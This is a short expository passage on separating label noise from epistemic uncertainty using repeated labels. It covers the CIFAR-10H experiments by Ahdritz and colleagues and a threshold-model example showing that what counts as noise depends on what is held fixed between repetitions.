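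The number of inputs required can also grow quickly. With ten classes, there are 55 possible combinations of two labels but 92,378 combinations of ten, and the guarantee requires enough inputs to estimate how often each occurs.

Ahdritz and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by their most likely class and its forecast probability. The error in the noise estimate fell as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from unusual angles or in close-up, which people identified easily. Those with the highest share of noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

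Repeated labels are not always available. For example, a patient's illness has only one outcome. Asking a second doctor measures how much doctors disagree, not how random the illness is.

Which variation counts as noise also depends on what stays the same between repetitions. Suppose the threshold model receives only the sign of x. If both labels in a pair come from the same x, they always agree, and the pair method gives a squared error of 1/4. If they come from different values of x with the same sign, they agree only half the time, and the method gives zero. Excess risk, which takes the recorded inputs as given, is also zero.
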